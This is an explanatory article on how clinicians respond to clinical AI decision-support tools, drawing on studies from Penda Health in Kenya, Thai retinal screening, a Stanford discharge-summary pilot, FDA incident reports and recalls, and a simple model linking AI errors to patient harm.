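In a 2017 study of 112 American primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder in the record system for each additional one they received in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The study found no sign that clinicians gradually tired of a newly introduced alert. That suggests removing repeats, as the eight-hour silence does, may help more than periodically replacing old alerts with new ones.

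Prompts during a procedure can have a similar effect. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which endoscopists became less responsive to repeated computer prompts over a sequence of colonoscopies. The AI's benefit could therefore shrink over a day of procedures even if it remained equally good at spotting polyps.

Clinicians can also stop using a tool that never interrupts them. A study of 1,138 patients, published in *Nature Medicine*, tested SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, for four weeks in one of two parallel units of a busy emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Physicians' use of the system still fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

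The odds that a physician would open the software fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If a physician opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, the share would be about 10% after eight hours. Patients who arrive near the end of a shift, when doctors are most tired, would benefit least from the tool.

Yesil blames shift fatigue for the whole decline. But tiredness within a shift doesn't explain why use fell from one week to the next, unless shifts were getting longer. Physicians may have tried the software out of curiosity and then kept using it for cases where it helped. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If they chose those cases well, much of the drop did no harm, and the average length of stay was the same in both units (4.9 hours).

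In all these cases, people respond differently to the model while its accuracy stays the same, so a manufacturer that monitors only accuracy would not notice the change.

### From a button to a traffic light in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both an on-demand tool and an automatic one. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a button in the record system that sent a visit's details to a language model and returned its advice.

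*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the tool grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong’o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to choose to consult, because someone who is sure of a wrong diagnosis sees no reason to consult it.

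*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's reviewers found many visits in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice from the AI. Yet clinicians who rated the advice gave it a thumbs-up 99.5% of the time.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that ran in the background. It checked each visit as the clinician filled in the record, and it returned a colour. Green meant no concern, and yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Red produced a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on but could acknowledge without changing the plan.

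Penda then had to make a series of adjustments, some before launch and some after.

| What Penda noticed | What Penda changed |
|---|---|
| Advice came after the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient | The software now ran each time the clinician left a key field in the record |
| Small gaps in the patient's history set off too many red alerts | It relaxed the threshold for history, but missing vital signs still turned the light red |
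| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering a new check |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | A green tick told them the check had finished |
| Answers slowed down when many clinicians used the system at once | Engineers rewrote the code, and answers took under three seconds on average |
| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines | Coaches asked them to write notes during the visit |

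The last row describes a habit that predated AI Consult and was mostly harmless without it. Once the tool was in use, the habit kept the new check from working, because patients could receive the wrong medicine before the software had processed the prescription.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran silently so that researchers could see what it would have displayed. The study, which OpenAI funded and helped to run, covered 39,849 visits. Its main measure of response was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the visit was still red when the software last checked it.

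In the first weeks, this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were leaving serious warnings unresolved about as often as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. The clinicians who ignored the most warnings did not improve in the same way, and their rates got worse towards the end.

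Independent doctors who did not know which group a visit came from looked for errors in a sample of the records. During the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the coaching began, they made 12.7% fewer. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%.

The coaching may not explain the difference between the two periods, because Penda was also speeding up the software and refining its thresholds during the first month. The coaching was not randomised, and the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap. The result supports the package as a whole, so a hospital that bought the software without the rest of the package should not expect the same benefit.

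Clinicians can also turn a red light green by writing more, without changing the patient's care. Those with the tool wrote longer notes, and the doctors who looked for errors saw only the notes. Better notes are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because wrong prescriptions also became less common. But eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later randomised trial examined patient outcomes more directly.

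Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment and 34% of those left in green, so a clinician who took green as approval of the treatment plan would have been wrong about a third of the time by the reviewers' standards. For tests and scans, the colours had no detectable relationship to errors (29% in red, 31% in green). However, two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed.

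The check also lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. At those speeds, a clinician working eight hours without a break could see about 29 patients with the tool, compared with 37 without it. If a clinic has no spare capacity, fewer errors per visit may come with longer queues.

Early in the first month of the rollout, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and later died. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and Penda did not yet record acknowledgements. No fallback sent the warning to a second person. A rule that sent unacknowledged red alerts about low oxygen to the nurse in charge would have given staff another chance to act, whatever had gone wrong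 on the clinician's screen.

### Workarounds in Thai clinics

A well-known account of staff working around a medical AI tool comes from 11 clinics in Thailand. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how the clinics had used software that checks photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. Previously, nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The software was meant to provide one within minutes.

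To avoid mistakes, the software did not grade unclear photographs. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed uploads. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see an eye specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a lost day's pay. Nurses tried repeatedly to get a usable picture. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they thought the trip would be an unnecessary hardship.

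The software's refusal, like other ways of withholding doubtful answers, was a sensible precaution on its own. Here it moved the problem from the software to the referral system, which had little capacity to handle it. The nurses' response then spared some patients a wasted journey, but those patients also went without a quick screening result.

Google and the clinics later changed the rule to restore a human judgement that the first design had left out. Eye specialists looked at the unclear photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

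### Changes that restore a check and changes that remove one

To judge a workaround, a hospital should ask whether somebody still compares the AI's output with other evidence before care follows it.

| Local change | Effect on the check |
|---|---|
| Duke nurses read the chart and phone the doctor | Adds one, as long as nurses have time |
| Penda clinicians write notes after the patient leaves the room | Removes it, because the advice comes too late |
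| Penda coaches clinicians to write notes during the visit | Restores it |
| Thai nurses discourage patients from AI screening | Removes the AI's check, and the patient returns to the slower route |
| Eye specialists look at the images the software rejects | Restores human judgement |
| A hospital silences repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours | Frees up attention, but removes a second warning if the patient gets worse |
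| An emergency department treats an unflagged head scan as clear | Removes the radiologist's timely reading |

Timestamps are probably the easiest way to tell the two kinds of change apart. Suppose staff at a clinic acknowledged 95 of 100 red alerts about prescriptions. If 30 of those acknowledgements came after the patient had collected the medicine, only 65 alerts could have prevented a mistake. A falling share of timely responses is a sign that staff have adapted in a way that removes the check, even if the overall acknowledgement rate is high.

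Timestamps record when someone responded to an alert but not whether they thought about it, so a doctor who closes every pop-up within a second would have perfect response times. The hospital therefore also needs to review a random sample of outputs, including alerts that staff overrode and patients the tool did not flag. For the head CT tool, the hospital could take 50 unflagged scans a month and check how long each one waited and the final diagnosis.

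Running the software silently for some clinicians, as Penda did for half of its own, provides a comparison group. If staff who can see the warnings leave them unresolved as often as staff who cannot, the alerts are having no effect. Penda noticed its problem this way within a month.

Managers should also watch staff work and ask them about it. Penda's team found the slow response times by shadowing clinicians at every clinic, after testing had missed them. Staff will describe a shortcut honestly only if they don't expect to be punished for it, and a manager who hears about one should ask what problem it solves. If managers forbid late note-taking without giving clinicians time to write during the visit, clinicians will probably find another workaround.

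### Who keeps watching after launch

All of this takes continuing work, and hospitals may not be doing much of it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

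The headline goes further than that finding. Researchers often write up a deployment soon after it starts and may leave out routine arrangements such as a monthly safety meeting, so a deployment may have had oversight that the study doesn't mention. Yesil also does not give the review's title or authors, so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal. Penda, at least, tracked its clinicians' responses after launch and investigated safety reports during its study.

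Other reviews also found little published about how clinicians respond to live tools. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) covers 50 studies, 12 of them in live care. Only four of the 50 reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and the rates ranged from 12% to 38%. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, states that most AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that hospitals seldom have money for this.

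The lack of follow-up matters because tools and patients both change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model used nationwide by the American veterans' health service that produced more false positives over time. As false alarms increase, the outputs get worse and clinicians have more reason to ignore them, but tracking accuracy alone would reveal only the first problem.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes monitoring clinicians as well as software, including how often doctors override the tool, whether staff use it for purposes the manufacturer did not intend, and whether they have been trained. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add the time staff spend verifying outputs and the number of unresolved outputs. They want hospitals to measure these before launch, soon after it, and again whenever the workflow changes. A department that drops its second night radiologist would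 then have to reassess its head CT tool, even though the software had not changed.

Someone must also be responsible for acting on the results. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic sepsis model and the Thai clinics as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear who should monitor a tool and correct it. In the Epic case, the company controlled the model, each hospital set the threshold, and ward staff dealt with the false alarms. A nurse who noticed that most alerts were useless could not change the model or the threshold. The proposal for monitoring under the AI Act would have the manufacturer and the hospital divide these duties during purchase negotiations, when the hospital can still refuse to sign.

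## What is known about actual patient harm

Most experiments end when the clinician gives an answer, and most monitoring stops once it has recorded whether staff responded. There is far less evidence on how often an error gets past everyone and hurts a patient. Even a hospital that monitors an AI tool closely may not learn whether a wrong output ever injured anyone. How often such injuries happen is the third point on which the three views of clinician review differ.

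Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network that introduced AI Consult. Researchers there have audited patients' records and run a randomised trial.

### An audit of 1,469 visits

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get the AI's advice. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these visits, comparing the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes.

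The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and rated 37 of them as major concerns. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine, followed by failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so it affected the final record in 67. They did not act on it in the other 48 (42%).

The tool also helped clinicians correct their own mistakes. Reviewers had safety concerns about the original notes in 547 visits. After seeing the AI's advice, clinicians removed the risk completely in 67 of these visits and partly in 51. The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but the detailed results do not. In one visit, a clinician had recorded a child's cough and stomach pain but no bowel problem. The AI flagged long-term soiling and possible constipation, and the clinician examined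 the child again and started treatment.

Follow-up reviews found no patient whose health had suffered because of the harmful recommendations. This is reassuring, but an unnecessary antibiotic seldom causes an obvious injury, and a patient who got worse and went to another hospital might not appear in Penda's records. Sixty-seven visits are also too few to rule out an injury that occurs in 1% of cases of bad advice.

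Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful outputs but only 22% of beneficial ones, and concluded that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice. The two rates may not be comparable. When the researchers rechecked the outputs rated as major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas acting on good advice usually means changing the plan. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of visits. A general habit of leaving plans unchanged would raise the rate for harmful advice and lower the rate for good advice, even if clinicians were not especially inclined to accept bad advice.

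Where the AI's output only supported an existing mistake, the patient would probably have received the same treatment without the AI. The audit had no comparison group, so it cannot confirm this. The ratings are also uncertain, because one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns and many of the 37 were matters of judgement.

### A randomised trial in the same clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the later, automatic version of AI Consult in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups of patients instead of individuals. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

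Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event or death. Family doctors decided which events counted. Neither the research assistants nor the family doctors knew which group a patient was in.

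Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Given that interval, the trial did not show a clear difference in either direction.

The raw and adjusted results may point in opposite directions because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from some clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the tool group and 9% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the other. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

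| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 18 of 600 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both together | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each of these clinics but worse overall, because most of the patients treated with it came from the clinic where failures are common. If this happened at Penda, the adjusted figure is the better estimate. But a result that changes direction after adjustment depends more on the statistical model than one that doesn't.

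### What size of harm the trial could have missed

There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial, and independent reviewers judged none of them to be related to the tool. The paper concludes in its abstract that AI assistance "was safe", but warns in its discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that readers should not treat the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

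The researchers designed the trial to detect a large benefit, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large increase in ordinary treatment failures is unlikely.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about serious harm. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. At the upper end, the tool would nearly double the risk, from 3.7 patients per 1,000 to about 7. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. In each group, this was more than the number who died or were hospitalized, so a few hospital admissions among the missing patients could have changed the comparison.

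The trial was far too small to assess deaths alone. If the tool caused one extra death in every 10,000 patients, there would be about a 63% chance of no such death among 4,693 patients. Penda's clinics handled more than 78,000 visits in the three months covered by the audit. If clinicians had used the tool in all of them, that rate would have meant about eight extra deaths. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

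Reviewers can partly make up for small numbers by examining each death individually. If a child dies after receiving a wrong dose that the AI suggested, a careful reviewer should find the connection. The AI's role is harder to recognise when a patient dies because a clinician saw a green light and stopped looking for other explanations, since the record would show only an ordinary missed diagnosis.

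Some mixing between the groups may also have masked the tool's effects. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss patients, and a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. The researchers note that such mixing could mask a benefit, but it could also mask harm.

The trial also suggests that questionable decisions rarely lead to serious outcomes. In the earlier audit, reviewers thought that 9% of clinicians' original notes carried a risk of severe or life-threatening harm. In the trial, only about 0.4% of patients treated without the tool died or went into hospital within two weeks. These were different patients, and some harms take longer than two weeks to appear, but ratings of potential harm still seem to be a poor substitute for counting injuries.

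### When clinicians ignore good advice

A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. A diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues gives counts of how clinicians responded to each kind of advice.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
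|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Clinicians did not follow 17 of the 42 pieces of unsafe advice (40%), close to the 42% in the audit. They also rejected 22% of the good advice. So they could tell the two apart to some extent, although 42 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

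The panel judged that clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the AI's advice were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. In 487 of these, the clinician followed the advice partly, in 214 not at all, and in only 15 fully. By the panel's judgement, then, the usual mistake was using the AI too little. Similarly, the audit found 362 visits in which clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI, compared with 67 in which they adopted harmful advice.

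Whether an ignored warning counts as harm from clinical AI depends on what care it is compared with. If a clinician dismisses a correct warning about a child's low oxygen, the child is at greater risk than if the clinician had acted on it, but usually at no greater risk than without the software. An ignored warning can still leave patients worse off than ordinary care if the clinic has relaxed another check, for instance by asking senior staff to review fewer records because the software now reviews them all.

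Leaving ignored warnings out of a count of harm would also make clinicians who reject good and bad advice alike look safer than they are. A count limited to wrong outputs would omit the infant who died during the AI Consult rollout after several red alerts about oxygen.

The figure of 716 probably overstates how often clinicians were careless. A clinician may have had a good reason that they did not record in the notes, such as a parent who could not pay for a test. Partly following the advice may also be enough to keep a patient safe. The panel looked only at visits with a red alert, so its figure does not describe clinicians' decisions in general.

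Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of reviewers giving a higher rating to the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher in the tool group. But treatment failures did not clearly fall, which may be because most patients in primary care recover anyway or because clinicians left much of the tool's advice unused.

### AI-drafted discharge summaries

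Doctors in an American hospital have tested a tool for discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened in hospital and what care the patient still needs. The tool's mistakes could affect patients after they go home. For example, if a summary leaves out a follow-up scan, nobody may order it.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot on a Stanford Health Care ward, whose results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. Every night, a system using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays and emailed them to 11 doctors. It produced 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and doctors used its text in 57% of the final documents.

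The doctors gave safety feedback on 100 drafts. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm, even unedited. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that the instruction in question posed no risk. Doctors noted omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. Typical omissions were plans for stable long-term conditions and doubts about the diagnosis.

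These ratings describe what might have happened if a draft had gone out unchanged, and do not show whether any patient was harmed. They also depend on doctors noticing what was wrong. The researchers wrote that doctors could identify the omissions during review, but the researchers could count only the omissions that someone had identified. A doctor who forgot about a follow-up scan would neither add it to the draft nor report it as missing. A better test would have a second doctor compare the final summary with the full record, then check months later whether the patient received the planned care. Doctors' own summaries also leave things out, so the 25% would be more informative if compared with the same figure for summaries written without AI.

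### Reports to the FDA

Incident reports cover far more patients than any trial. The FDA collects them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and anyone else can report voluntarily.

Australian researchers read 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Forty-three described harm to a patient. In 18 reports (7%), the main problem was how someone used the device, and 10 of those (56%) involved harm. In the other 248, the main problem was the device itself, and 33 (13%) involved harm. Harm was therefore about four times as common in reports of use problems as in reports of device problems.

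The 18 reports have little to do with automation bias among clinicians, so they don't show that clinicians' misplaced trust in AI is especially dangerous. Eleven involved mistakes in operating a device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. Six concerned a heart monitor that people use at home. Five of those users got a normal rhythm reading while they were having a heart attack, which the monitor was not designed to detect, and one of them delayed seeking help as a result. In the remaining case, a patient received the insulin that the software had recommended but not the carbohydrate meant to go with it.

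The researchers attributed only 25 of the 266 reports to errors in the algorithm. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, largely because of mechanical faults. More than half of the 43 harmful events were extra X-ray exposures, typically because staff had to repeat a scan.

Reporting habits could also produce the fourfold difference. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 user mistakes and 10 of 1,000 device faults injure a patient. Hospitals and manufacturers report every injury, but only 1% of the harmless mistakes. They report half of the harmless faults, because a fault might recur. The database would then contain about 20 reports of user mistakes, half of them with harm, and 505 reports of device faults, 2% of them with harm. User mistakes would appear 25 times as likely to cause harm as device faults, even though the true rates are equal.

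The same problem makes MAUDE a poor source for how often people catch errors in time. The Australian researchers found only 11 near misses, in which somebody noticed a problem, such as an overdose of insulin or radiation, in time to prevent harm. A radiologist who overrules a wrong flag on a head scan is doing routine work and has no reason to report it to the FDA.

### A count without a denominator

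Counts of reports about AI devices differ widely, mainly because researchers chose different devices and years. Lin, Jain and colleagues' *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) linked reports to 691 devices, and Babic, Cohen and colleagues' *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) linked reports to 823. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), used the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products, which the agency says is incomplete.

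| Who counted | Reports | What the reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Australian researchers | 266 | 43 events with harm, including two deaths |
| Lin and colleagues | 489 | 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 91% malfunctions; two events labelled as deaths |
| Reuters | At least 1,401 | At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming |

None of these totals is a rate, because MAUDE does not record how often each device is used. For example, a tool with 50 reports in five million uses would have one-tenth the reporting rate of a tool with five reports in 50,000 uses. Babic and colleagues point out that a high count can also mean that a manufacturer is conscientious about reporting. In their data, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports.

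The individual reports often lack detail. In the same data, 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional, and none recorded where the event happened. Both events labelled as deaths involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device.

A reporting system built around malfunctions is also poorly suited to AI errors. A head CT tool that misses a bleed may still be performing within its stated accuracy, in which case there is no malfunction to report. The hospital might record the elderly man's injury as a delay in reading the scan and never link it to the order of the list. If the tool misses more bleeds in very old patients than in others, no single case will reveal the pattern. It therefore can't be concluded from the small number of reported injuries that AI rarely harms patients, or from the large number of malfunctions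 that it often does.

Information from before a device goes on sale adds little to what is known about patient harm. Lin and colleagues found that only three of the 691 devices had published summaries that reported patient outcomes.

### What recalls add

A recall is when a company corrects or withdraws a product because of a problem, which can happen before anyone is injured. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of those within 458 days of authorisation.

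The researchers also looked at safety reports and manufacturers' notices about each device. The most frequently reported type of problem was usage, meaning that people had not used the product as the manufacturer expected, which appeared for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. People who emphasise the organisation of work might take this as support for their view, since a device can fail when a hospital uses it in ways its designers did not imagine.

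The link between usage problems and recalls is uncertain. Manufacturers recalled 39% of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem and 38% of the 26 with a reported output problem. After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem roughly tripled the rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from no increase to more than a tenfold increase. The "usage problem" label is also open to dispute. In several of the FDA reports that the Australian researchers read, manufacturers blamed user error and said the device had worked as designed, but a confusing display can lead to the same report as a careless user.

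Devices without a clinical performance study had a higher recall rate than those with one (7.8% against 2.6%). Better testing may prevent problems, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Manufacturers recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2% of software sold alone, but hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Lawsuits over surgical navigation

The most serious public allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which displays the position of a surgeon's instruments inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. According to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports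 describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

All of these reports are unconfirmed. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Reuters does not give the number of operations before and after the change, so the rise could be partly due to wider use of the system. A report made after the company added AI also does not show that the AI was at fault. The FDA says that such reports cannot establish blame on their own, and that it sometimes receives several about one incident.

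Two patients who had strokes after operations in Texas in 2022 and 2023 have sued. Both allege that damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, led to the stroke, and that the system's AI contributed. One also alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the AI and any alleged injury. Tuoi Tre News reports that Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

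If the patients are right, their cases would be commission errors with almost no chance for review. A surgeon who relies on a screen to locate an instrument may have no other view of the artery beside it, and the artery can tear before anyone checks the display against a second source. The injuries would provide no evidence about harm from AI if the companies are right that they were complications of surgery.

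Both lawsuits were still under way in February 2026. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the two sides in a case about AI-guided surgical tools to resolve a dispute over the exchange of evidence (Mealey's, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026). This is apparently the later of the two lawsuits. Records of what the system displayed during the operation could help show whether it misled the surgeon. The public may never see them, because a court order already restricts access to some of the material.

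## Modelling and measuring the path from error to harm

Trials have been too small to count rare injuries from clinical AI, and incident databases don't record how often people use each device. A hospital can instead estimate the risk by splitting the path from error to injury into steps and multiplying their estimated probabilities.

### Four rates

For an error to injure a patient, the AI must produce a harmful output, the clinician must fail to intercept it, any later check must also fail, and the patient must then suffer an injury. This gives a simple formula:

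probability of harm = harmful-output rate × clinician miss rate × later-check miss rate × injury rate

The clinician miss rate is one minus the interception rate. Each rate applies only to cases that got through the step before. For example, the later-check miss rate is the share of the errors missed by the clinician that pharmacists and nurses also miss. These errors may be harder to spot than most. If the rates are defined this way, multiplying them gives an exact result, even when the steps influence each other.

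If the hazardous situation starts when care begins to follow the wrong output, P1 is the harmful-output rate times the two miss rates, and P2 is the injury rate. A pharmacist who refuses to dispense the wrong drug therefore lowers P1. Some later checks lower P2 instead, such as when a nurse sees a rash after the first dose and stops the drug.

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose a shorter formula for any industry. They multiply the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. Including severity is useful because a rash and a stroke should not count equally. But they assume that only failures cause harm, and that harm is certain once a failed output takes effect. These assumptions fit medicine less well than their main example,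 a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Most patients who take an unnecessary antibiotic suffer no lasting injury, so a clinical model needs a separate injury rate. Correct outputs can also cause harm, as when extra referrals overwhelm a skin clinic, and neither formula covers that.

### The Kenyan audit as a worked example

Agweyu and colleagues' audit of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics provides two of the four rates. It found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those 115 (58%) appeared fully or partly in the clinician's final notes. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.6%, the share of visits that ended with all or part of a harmful recommendation in the record.

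Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 visits during the three-month audit. If those visits resembled the sample, about 1,700 ended this way. The true number could be quite different, because the sample covered only one of the four kinds of advice clinicians could request.

Averages also hide large differences between groups of patients. The published counts by age give these rates.

| Patient's age | Visits with a harmful output | Clinician miss rate | Visits that kept a harmful recommendation |
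|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 24 of 350 (7%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 4.6% |
| 5–17 | 20 of 225 (9%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 5.8% |
| 18–39 | 56 of 730 (8%) | 25 of 56 (45%) | 3.4% |
| 40–59 | 15 of 150 (10%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8.7% |
| 60 and over | 0 of 14 | No cases | 0% |

A clinic with equal numbers of patients aged 18–39 and 40–59 would have a rate of about 6%, even with the same software and equally careful clinicians. The figure for ages 40–59 is based on only 15 harmful outputs, so it may be partly due to chance. Even so, anyone applying one clinic's average to another should first compare the two clinics' patients.

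The record is only a proxy for the care patients received. A clinician may change a prescription after talking to the patient and not update the notes, or the patient may never buy the drug. The clinician may also have decided on a treatment before consulting the AI but not yet recorded it, in which case the reviewers would have attributed that decision to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what clinicians had in mind. The true share of patients whose care followed harmful advice could therefore be higher or lower than 4.6%.

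The audit did not count how often a pharmacist or colleague stopped a mistake after the clinician had finished the notes, so the rate at which these later checks miss mistakes is unknown. The injury rate is also unknown, though follow-up reviews found no injuries from the harmful recommendations. If those reviews missed nothing, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 4.4% of the visits that kept harmful advice lead to an injury. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives an upper limit of about two injuries per 1,000 visits, or roughly 73 in three months of use, and the lower limit is zero. Narrowing that range much would require following far more patients.

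Some hospitals may add a later check by having a second AI review the first one's work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI models used to check AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing missing information. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not make detection good enough to use. The paper contrasts this with Biro and colleagues' study of draft replies to patients, in which doctors caught omissions and factual errors about equally often, but only a quarter to a third of each. An AI reviewer may therefore leave the later-check miss rate for omissions close to 100%.

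### Changing the interception rate

The next table holds the audit's harmful-output rate constant and varies the interception rate. Its injury estimates also use a later-check miss rate of 80% and an injury rate of 1%, both of which are invented.

| Interception rate | Harmful recommendations kept, per 10,000 visits | Injuries per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 783 | 6.3 |
| 42% (the audit) | 456 | 3.6 |
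| 60% | 313 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 157 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 78 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 39 | 0.3 |

Harm is proportional to the share of harmful outputs that clinicians miss, so raising the interception rate from 90% to 95% halves the injuries, as does raising it from 80% to 90%. Starting from the 42% interception rate in the audit, clinicians would have to intercept 71% of harmful outputs to halve the injuries.

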